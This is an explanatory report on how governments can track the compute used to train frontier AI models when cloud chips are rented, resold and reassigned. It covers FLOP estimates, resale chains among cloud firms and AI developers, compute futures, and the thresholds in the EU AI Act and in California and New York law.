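# Tracking frontier training compute when cloud capacity is fungible and resold

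## What is training compute, and why would a government want to track it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. During training, a developer runs large amounts of text, images or practice problems through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training the most capable models, usually called frontier models, takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and many developers rent them from cloud companies at an hourly price per chip.

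Governments have used training compute to decide which models deserve oversight. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. Other rules and proposals would require companies that rent out the chips to identify their customers.

Tracking training compute requires someone to add up the operations used to train a model and identify who performed them. This is routine bookkeeping when a company trains on its own machines, but it gets harder when capacity is fungible, meaning that an hour on one chip serves a buyer as well as an hour on any similar chip. A customer can then rent from several sellers at once, or from a reseller who has rented the chips from someone else.

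### From chips to operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP/s, operations per second. FLOP/s is like a car's speed and FLOP like the distance it has driven, so getting from one to the other takes a length of time:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

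Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Nvidia's H100 is no longer the newest chip, but it is still a common yardstick. Its peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take roughly 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip rented for one hour). Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s. A training run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth as much compute, which is 7 million GPU-hours or about 3,250 H100s for 90 days.

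In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers who commit for a year tend to pay less. Their rate was $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At prices from $2.35 to $3.53 an hour, renting the chips for a 10^26 run costs between $165 million and $250 million, and for a 10^25 run between $17 million and $25 million. Almost no one can afford the larger run, but a well-funded start-up can afford the smaller one.

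The 40% is a fairly generous assumption. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a paper for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for the main stages of training when they estimated costs. They modelled the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips. A 10^26-operation run needs 80 million GPU-hours at 35% and 187 million at 15%. For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the graded results, they assumed only 5% to 20% in their main text and less in their appendix, because much of the time goes into generating the attempts. If a developer did all 10^26 operations at 5%, the run would need more than 560 million GPU-hours.

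The number of GPU-hours also depends on numerical precision. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or in 8, and it computes faster but less exactly with 8. Denain and Wu took 1,513 trillion FLOP/s as the 8-bit peak, which reduces the 70 million GPU-hours to 46 million. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, puts the usual speedup at 2 times on older chips (35 million GPU-hours) and 4.4 times on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Lower precision reduces the time and rent, but not the number of operations needed to train a given model on a given dataset. SB 53's threshold covers both integer and floating-point operations, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much towards 10^26 as a 16-bit one.

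Because of these uncertainties, an invoice for 70 million H100-hours could represent very different amounts of compute. In 16-bit arithmetic, the total is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 15% utilisation and 10^26 at 40%. In 8-bit arithmetic, which usually doubles throughput, 40% utilisation gives 2 × 10^26. California's threshold falls in the middle of that range. The developer's engineers know the utilisation and the precision, but the company that sent the invoice cannot tell either from the hours it billed.

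Developers can also calculate training compute from the model's parameter count and the size of its dataset, which a cloud provider that sees only chips and hours doesn't know. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By the rule of thumb, that implies a dataset of about 15.6 trillion tokens.

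### Why governments settled on compute

A government that wants to supervise AI development could try to watch the data, the algorithms or the computing. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and carry across borders in their heads. Computing is easier to watch because it needs chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house, cool and supply with electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the power draw and estimated chip count of OpenAI's fleet. At that ratio, 32,500 H100s draw about 35 megawatts, enough for some 28,000 American homes.

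*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) was the first full statement of the case for regulating AI through compute. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several universities and institutes. The case is that compute is measurable, that frontier developers need a great deal of it, and that few firms supply it. Later evidence supports some of these claims more than others.

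Anyone with a developer's records can measure training compute, but it is much harder for outsiders. Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks used less but could not confidently rule out. Where developers had published too little, Epoch inferred training compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. For one of them, Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Estimates this imprecise are good enough for charting a trend but not for deciding whether a company has broken the law, which is a fair argument for requiring developers or their suppliers to report compute.

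The claim about quantity looked very strong until recently. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times the 2.1 × 10^25 or so used for OpenAI's GPT-4. Growth at that pace keeps frontier training expensive and limits the number of companies doing it, which helps a regulator with a small staff.

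On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less, and that some of these were among the most capable in the industry. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026) reported the statement in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, along with his explanation that better algorithms account for much of the recent progress. His claim allows for exceptions, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's very strongest models used more. Even so, a developer can evidently get close to the frontier, and sometimes reach it, with less compute than outsiders had supposed.

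That is a stronger objection to any particular threshold than to tracking compute at all. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP still takes about 21 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or close to 10,000 H100s for 90 days, and a developer has to assemble that much capacity deliberately. But as the amount of compute that matters falls, more places can supply it.

AI compute is concentrated in a few companies and countries. Epoch estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US government therefore has most of the machines within its borders and can easily reach most of the big owners.

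The remainder is still large in absolute terms. Under one of its assumptions about how long new chips take to install, Epoch AI estimates that about 12 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total capacity) were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Excluding the big five's 71% leaves roughly 3.5 million, enough for about a hundred simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP if their owners used them for nothing else. Concentration therefore reduces the work of monitoring compute, but dangerous quantities still exist outside the five companies.

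Another reason to track compute is timing. Testers can examine a model's abilities only once the model exists, but the chips must be running before then, so a regulator who can see the chips could in principle learn of a large project while it is still under way. This matters most for developers the regulator doesn't know about. OpenAI or Google will answer if a regulator asks how much compute a model took. The regulator wouldn't know to ask an unknown company, or a known one hiding behind a shell company, and would have to find it through the computing capacity it buys.

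### Chips owned, capacity rented, operations spent

"Tracking compute" can mean counting the chips a company owns, the GPU-hours it rents, or the operations used to train one model. A regulator could count chips from sales and export records, and rented GPU-hours appear on bills. The compute thresholds in AI laws apply to the operations used to train a model, and only the developer has a complete record of those.

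When a company buys chips and trains one model on them, the counts move together, and any of them will do as a stand-in for the others. Renting pulls them apart. Suppose Firm A owns 32,500 H100s and trains nothing. Firm B owns no chips and rents all of A's for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, this is what the records could look like:

| What Firm B does with the capacity | Chips B owns | GPU-hours A bills to B | Most FLOP B spends on one model |
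|---|---|---|---|
| Trains one model | 0 | 70 million | 10^26 |
| Trains ten models of equal size | 0 | 70 million | 10^25 |
| Rents half on to others, trains one model on the rest | 0 | 70 million | 5 × 10^25 |
| Rents all of it on to others | 0 | 70 million | 0 |

A register of chip owners would list A but not B in all four cases, and A's billing records would be identical, even though the quantity that matters under the law ranges from zero to 10^26. In the last row, one of B's customers may well have trained a 10^26 model, but that customer's name is in B's files, not A's. An owner's records can also understate the compute used to train a model. If B trains on half of A's chips and rents the same number from another owner, its model can reach 10^26 while each owner's machines account for only half of it.

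Real developers are much like Firm B. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Denain and Wu, the Chinese developer MiniMax does all its research and development on rented cloud capacity.

Only part of a developer's rented capacity goes into training the models it releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers, over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of operations is probably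 somewhat higher. Epoch estimates that OpenAI also used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers.

The gap between a company's total computing capacity and the compute used to train any one model is widest at the largest companies. Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Running together at 40% utilisation, which no company would manage across a whole fleet, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. A government that knows OpenAI has this much capacity can infer almost nothing about whether a given model crossed a threshold. A small customer's total usage can rule out a large training run, since a firm that has had no more than a million H100-hours from all providers combined cannot have trained a 10^26 model on H100s.

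Even among the largest companies, the owner of a chip is not always its user. Google owns one of the world's largest fleets of chips and rents part of it to other companies. It also rents capacity from SpaceX, which has its own frontier laboratory, SpaceXAI, and rents to Anthropic as well. A regulator who counted chips by owner would attribute to Google chips that its cloud customers use, and to SpaceX chips that Google and Anthropic use.

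## How is AI computing capacity rented, resold and reallocated?

Companies rent out AI chips under several kinds of contract, and how much the seller knows about the buyer depends largely on which kind is used. A laboratory that reserves 30,000 chips for three years has to satisfy the seller's lawyers and bankers, while someone who wants eight chips for an afternoon may need only an email address and a payment card. After the first sale, resellers can pass chips on to other customers, and software can reassign them between jobs.

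### What the seller learns under each contract

In a multi-year reservation, the buyer commits to a stated number of chips, usually for a monthly fee. CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in renting out Nvidia chips, signed a five-year contract of this kind with OpenAI for $11.9 billion, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025). Sellers often borrow against these contracts to buy the chips, so they find out who the buyer is and whether it can pay. They also know how many chips the buyer wants connected together and from what date, which an engineer could use to guess the project's size. They don't need to know which models the buyer will train.

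To rent on-demand capacity, a customer opens an account, starts a machine, pays a posted price by the hour or the second, and stops when it likes. The seller has the customer's name, means of payment and hours of use. Large cloud providers also limit how many top-end chips a new account can start and ask for a reason before raising the limit, so unusually large buyers get extra scrutiny. But one company with four accounts can appear in the billing system as four customers.

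Spot capacity consists of chips that would otherwise be idle. The provider rents them out at a discount, through the same kind of account, and can take them back at short notice. The provider learns nothing extra about the customer, and its log is harder to read because a single week-long job may appear as dozens of short rentals on different machines.

Under a sublease, a company that has reserved capacity rents some of it to another company. The chip owner's customer is still the company that signed the reservation, and whether the owner learns who the subtenant is depends on the contract. An owner may insist on approving subtenants, but a reseller has a commercial reason not to reveal its customers to a supplier that could win their business directly.

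Marketplaces separate owners and customers the most. Sites such as Vast.ai let owners, including individuals with a few chips, advertise machines to strangers. The site collects the payment, sometimes in cryptocurrency, and passes on the owner's share. The owner can see that somebody is using the machine and for how long, but only the site has the customer's account details, which may be just an email address and a prepaid balance.

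### From chip owner to model developer

In June 2025 Reuters reported a resale chain with three well-known companies in it. CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google's cloud business, and Google would sell that capacity to OpenAI, along with some of its own, to help meet demand for services like ChatGPT. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and all three companies declined to comment. Nobody has published the underlying records, but each company would need certain ones to run its machines and send its bills:

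| Company | Its customer | Records it would need | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (owns the chips) | Google | Chip serial numbers, location, hours supplied to Google | Who Google's customers are |
| Google (resells) | OpenAI | Contract with OpenAI, hours billed, which machines OpenAI used | What OpenAI ran on them |
| OpenAI (develops models) | Users of its models | Which job used which chips, for how long and at what utilisation | Who owns the chips, unless Google discloses it |

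OpenAI was also a direct customer of CoreWeave, under the $11.9 billion contract and a later one worth up to $4 billion. CoreWeave's books would therefore record some of OpenAI's usage under OpenAI's name and the rest under Google's. If a regulator asked CoreWeave for the hours it had billed to OpenAI, the figure would be correct but would leave out the hours OpenAI used through Google.

In this case everyone probably knew who the end user was, because OpenAI had taken a $350 million stake in CoreWeave and reporters follow deals of this size. A small reseller passing on two thousand chips doesn't get that attention, and the chips' owner may know only the reseller's name.

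The chain can also begin before the cloud company. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt in June 2026 for a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction. The vehicle would buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. By August, Forkast put Anthropic's chip-lease debt in such vehicles at $71 billion. A register of chip owners would list these vehicles, whose files consist mainly of loan and lease documents.

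### AI developers that rent out their own chips

SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, became one of the largest sellers of computing to its rivals in 2026. In May, it agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus and Colossus II data centres for $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' securities filings and found that by October they had amended the deal so that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. In June, Google agreed to rent roughly 110,000 chips for $920 million a month (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*).

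These quantities far exceed the compute thresholds. The May agreement alone came to about 237 million GPU-hours a month. Even if every chip were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, that would be enough each month for three training runs of 10^26 operations.

Meta was building a business to sell its surplus capacity, according to *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). SpaceX also held talks about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest clouds, so it could in turn resell any capacity it leased.

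When an AI developer also rents out capacity in its data centre, the site's computing power is hard to attribute to any one company. SpaceX said in its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic. Colossus II's total electricity use would not show how its chips were divided between the two companies.

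Public filings don't always identify the customer, even for a contract this big. SpaceX's June prospectus named Anthropic, but its later filings do not. Its quarterly reports refer only to "Customer B", which accounted for 34.5% of third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported in late October that Customer B was Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors noted that the amounts fit.

Anthropic also buys computing capacity from several suppliers. Its draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud and $31 billion to Microsoft, plus up to $86 billion to the smaller clouds Nscale and Lambda, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Google supplies Anthropic and is also a customer of SpaceX. If Google offered its SpaceX chips to its own cloud customers, Anthropic could use SpaceX's machines through both companies, and neither seller could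 calculate the total.

These contracts can also end well before their stated terms. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX run into 2029, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice after the initial periods, which finish in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX might need to take the capacity back if computing became very scarce. A regulator that relied on the three-year terms could therefore be wrong about who is using hundreds of thousands of chips by summer 2027.

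### How software moves chips between jobs

Within a data centre, chips can change users much faster than that. Large fleets use a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs. If a customer asks for 512 H100s on neighbouring servers, the scheduler finds a group of free machines with the right chips and short network paths between them, then starts the job. If too few machines are free, it can stop less important jobs to make room.

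Spot customers are usually the first to lose their chips. Amazon's cloud gives them two minutes' warning and Google's about thirty seconds. Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters, the running averages used to adjust them, and the job's place in the training data. When chips become free again, the job can resume from its last checkpoint, losing only the work done since then.

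Developers need checkpoints anyway, because hardware fails. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on about 16,000 H100s. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a model of that size is about 5.7 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy to another data centre in under eight minutes. In 2022, Microsoft engineers described a scheduler called Singularity that could pause an AI job, move it to other machines and change the number of chips it used, without changes to the customer's code.

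A record that Customer X holds 512 particular chips can become outdated within minutes, because the provider can reassign them. A record that Customer X used 40,000 GPU-hours in March stays accurate however often the chips changed, as long as the provider logged every start and stop under the right account and kept the logs. An inspector who can read the running total therefore learns much more than one who visits once.

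Even a complete log omits some reallocation, because a customer with a large reservation typically runs its own scheduler to assign jobs to the chips. OpenAI could use 10,000 reserved chips to answer ChatGPT users by day and to train a model by night, and the provider's billing records would show one customer with 10,000 chips around the clock.

### A thousand scattered chips are not a cluster

Capacity is much less fungible for training than one would expect from hourly GPU prices, mainly because of the network connecting the servers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 1,000 H100s, in 125 servers of eight chips each. In the simplest method, each server works on a different slice of the data, and after every step all the servers must average their results before any can continue.

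If each step covers 4 million tokens, it takes about 7.2 × 10^17 operations (six per parameter per token). At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the thousand chips finish in 1.8 seconds. The servers must then average 60 gigabytes of results, which requires each one to send about 120 gigabytes. In a purpose-built cluster, where a server can send 400 gigabytes a second, this adds 0.3 seconds. If the servers are in different data centres with links of 10 gigabits a second, it adds 96 seconds, so each step takes more than forty times as long on identical chips. Developers have methods for training over slow links by exchanging results less often, but a buyer can't assume that they will work for a given model.

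Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three sites working together. Connecting Colossus 1 to the other sites caused network delays and mismatches between chips, according to a summary of their account in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A Chinese summary, *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* (卜), adds that the other sites were more than ten miles away and that Colossus 1 contained several generations of Nvidia chips. When different chips train one model together, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. SpaceX decided to rent out Colossus 1 and keep its newer sites for its own models.

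Yet on 1 June, less than two weeks before that report, SpaceX had told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on the contract and so didn't have to file it. Both accounts could be right, because answering one user's question takes only a single server or a small group of them, so a mixed and poorly connected site can serve millions of users well. Such a site can also run small experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Capacity is close to fungible for these kinds of work, but far from fungible for one very large training run.

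Chips also differ in speed and memory. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The H200 is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so it can hold a 60-billion-parameter model that would need two H100s. If a log records GPU-hours but not the type of chip, a compute estimate based on it can be wrong by more than a factor of two, even before accounting for utilisation.

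SpaceX's contracts show that a GPU is a poor unit of computing capacity. Dividing the monthly fee by the number of chips and the 730 hours in an average month gives about $5.30 per chip-hour for Anthropic's original deal and about $11.50 for Google's. Newer chips and other equipment included in the price may explain much of the difference.

The location of rented chips matters for legal reasons. A bank may have to keep its data in one country, and US export rules affect where Chinese firms can rent. How long the chips are available matters too, because a buyer who needs 10,000 connected chips for 90 days can't use 10,000 that are free for only one night.

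This mostly helps regulators. A developer that trains in the ordinary way needs thousands of similar, well-connected chips that are free for months, and few sellers can supply them, so it would be sensible for regulators to watch those sellers first. The advantage shrinks as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, where much of the work can run on whatever chips are available.

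### Price indices, futures and the size of the short-term market

Financial firms are nevertheless trying to turn the GPU-hour into a standard commodity. CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, planned to launch two compute futures on 5 October 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200, subject to regulatory review, according to its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). A future is an agreement that sets a price now for a later date. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* specifies that it settles in cash. Someone who bought one contract at $2.50 an hour would receive $365 if the index finished at $3.00.

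Futures on the price of computing do not transfer any chips. A developer that wanted to lock in the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run on H100s would need about 96,000 contracts and would still have to rent the chips. A regulator could learn from records of who holds the futures who is exposed to the price of computing, but very little about who is using the chips.

The launch date passed without approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives and had asked for public comment in August. The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported in September that CME would miss its date. *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive still hoped on 23 October for approval "sooner rather than later". CME's contracts therefore had no trading volumes to publish as of late October. The exchanges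 Nodal and Architect were also seeking permission in mid-November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026).

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives the agency's preliminary view that compute may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough to support futures. The agency believes most of the money goes through private two-party contracts at undisclosed prices. The indices behind CME's compute futures track on-demand rates, according to Markets Media's *CME, Silicon Data Offer First Compute Futures* (2026), so they may reveal little about what the largest customers pay.

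No good figure exists for the share of large-cluster capacity that companies sell through short-term or resale channels. The CFTC asked the public for the volumes of on-demand, spot and reserved sales, and for the number of buyers and sellers in each, which suggests that it doesn't have these figures. The total value of computing is also uncertain: the agency cited an estimate by Federico Bandi that the world's installed AI chips provide between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion of computing a year, including computing that the chips' owners use themselves.

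The closest thing to a figure for short-term compute covers only one buyer, Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company's amended prospectus put its short-term compute at $5.0 billion for one quarter. That is very close to the $5.03 billion SpaceX earned from Customer B in the third quarter, so much of it may be the SpaceX contracts rather than many small rentals. At $5.30 per GPU-hour, $5.0 billion would pay for more than 900 million GPU-hours, about thirteen times what a 10^26 run takes on H100s.

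## Which laws set compute thresholds, and does the number still mean anything?

Laws with compute thresholds include the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Their duties fall on the company that develops a model, regardless of who owns the chips.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
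| Threshold | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| Must the developer report its FLOP count? | Yes, within two weeks of knowing the model will cross | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
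| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). From 2028, it will also require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No other state had required that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

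### What European developers have to count

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". Its provider, the company that puts it on the European market, must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up a model's training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since a developer has to book its chips well ahead, it should estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure and the method. If it is under, the developer must keep a running total for as long as it keeps developing the model.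 A model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run exceeds the 10^25 threshold if the developer later adds 2.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning.

The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. As in California, numerical precision does not affect the count. Developers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that grade the main model's answers.

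They can also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, a method in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Suppose a parent model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of text, and a student model with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens that include this text. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24. The student's official total is 3.8 × 10^24, well under the threshold, even if training the parent took 5 × 10^26.

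Developers may estimate training compute from chip use or from parameter and token counts, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, another company could add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider, which is sixteen times the Act's own threshold of 10^25. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 FLOP, a limit fifty times lower. Companies that modify very large models therefore have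 a reason to find a high estimate of the original's compute.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. A company could take an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 2 × 10^24 and release a model trained with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The addition is less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's criterion the company isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify. However, the criterion is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute.

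### The American state laws

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a short report when they release the model and must report critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The civil penalties apply only to these large developers.

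Revenue is an odd test for a law about dangerous research. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. At the rental prices given earlier, that would pay for more than ten runs of 10^26 FLOP, but a company without revenue would not count as "large". An unknown developer hiding behind a shell company, the kind compute tracking is supposed to find, probably wouldn't either.

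The revenue test includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it, even through intermediaries. A rich parent company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by training through a subsidiary with no sales. The act has no similar rule for compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 6 × 10^25, it is unclear from the text whether either has "used" more than 10^26.

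None of the documents that SB 53 requires has to include the number of operations used to train a model, though they do have to include which languages the model supports and how to contact its developer.

New York's final act copies most of this, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also register and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is open and the deadline is 1 January.

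The legislature's first version covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Renting the chips for the 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the distillation example would cost roughly $6 million to $9 million, so that clause would probably have applied. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended act replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Its definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation. Developers now follow one definition in both states, but New York gave up the only provision in these laws that dealt directly with distillation.

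### The federal rule that never took effect

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order required companies training models above that level to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed collecting the reports every quarter, including plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule.

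The proposal would also have covered anyone who owned a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s and fast links between its machines, whether or not they trained anything on it. The US government could then have compared reports from developers with reports from some of the companies that supply them.

The comparison would have missed a lot, because a cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach the reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Firm A in the earlier example had about a third as many, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. It wouldn't have had to report its cluster, so the government would have heard of the run only from Firm A's customer.

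### Who checks the developer's sum?

All these laws rely on the developer to count its own operations, so an honest developer can comply easily however many times the compute has been resold. OpenAI, for example, can work out how much compute a model took even if it rented CoreWeave's chips through Google.

Resale matters when a developer lies about its training compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 14 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, but tells the Commission that it used 6 × 10^24. If it rented everything from one cloud provider, officials could compare the claim with the invoices. For the claim to be true, the chips would have had to run at 12% of their peak speed, which is low enough to justify hard questions. But if the company rented half the hours through a reseller that officials don't know about, the invoices they can find would cover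 only 7 million hours. The implied utilisation would then be 24%, which is well within the normal range, so the false report would look plausible.

The EU has the strongest legal powers to investigate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, including for refusing to hand over information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also request technical documentation on the computing and energy used in training, though the developer writes that documentation. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one for each model over the European threshold on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and there must be many more such models by now.

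Illinois's auditors may get closer to the records than any of these officials. An auditor inside the company could in principle recompute the total from its job logs, regardless of whose names are on the invoices. But a developer that has falsely counted itself below the threshold won't hire an auditor.

Employees are another check that resale can't weaken, because several engineers will usually know how large a training run was. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks when they report violations, and California's general whistleblower law protects other employees.

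California's legislators seem to have seen the problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions. It must consider, among other things, "external verifiability", meaning whether someone other than the developer can tell if the law applies. A FLOP count is hard for outsiders to verify when the developer rents its chips.

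### Is training compute still a good sign of danger?

Even an accurate count of training compute is useful only if it helps predict what a model can do. Sara Hooker, who then ran the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and capability is too loose and changes too fast. Hooker's examples include small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out seven months earlier.

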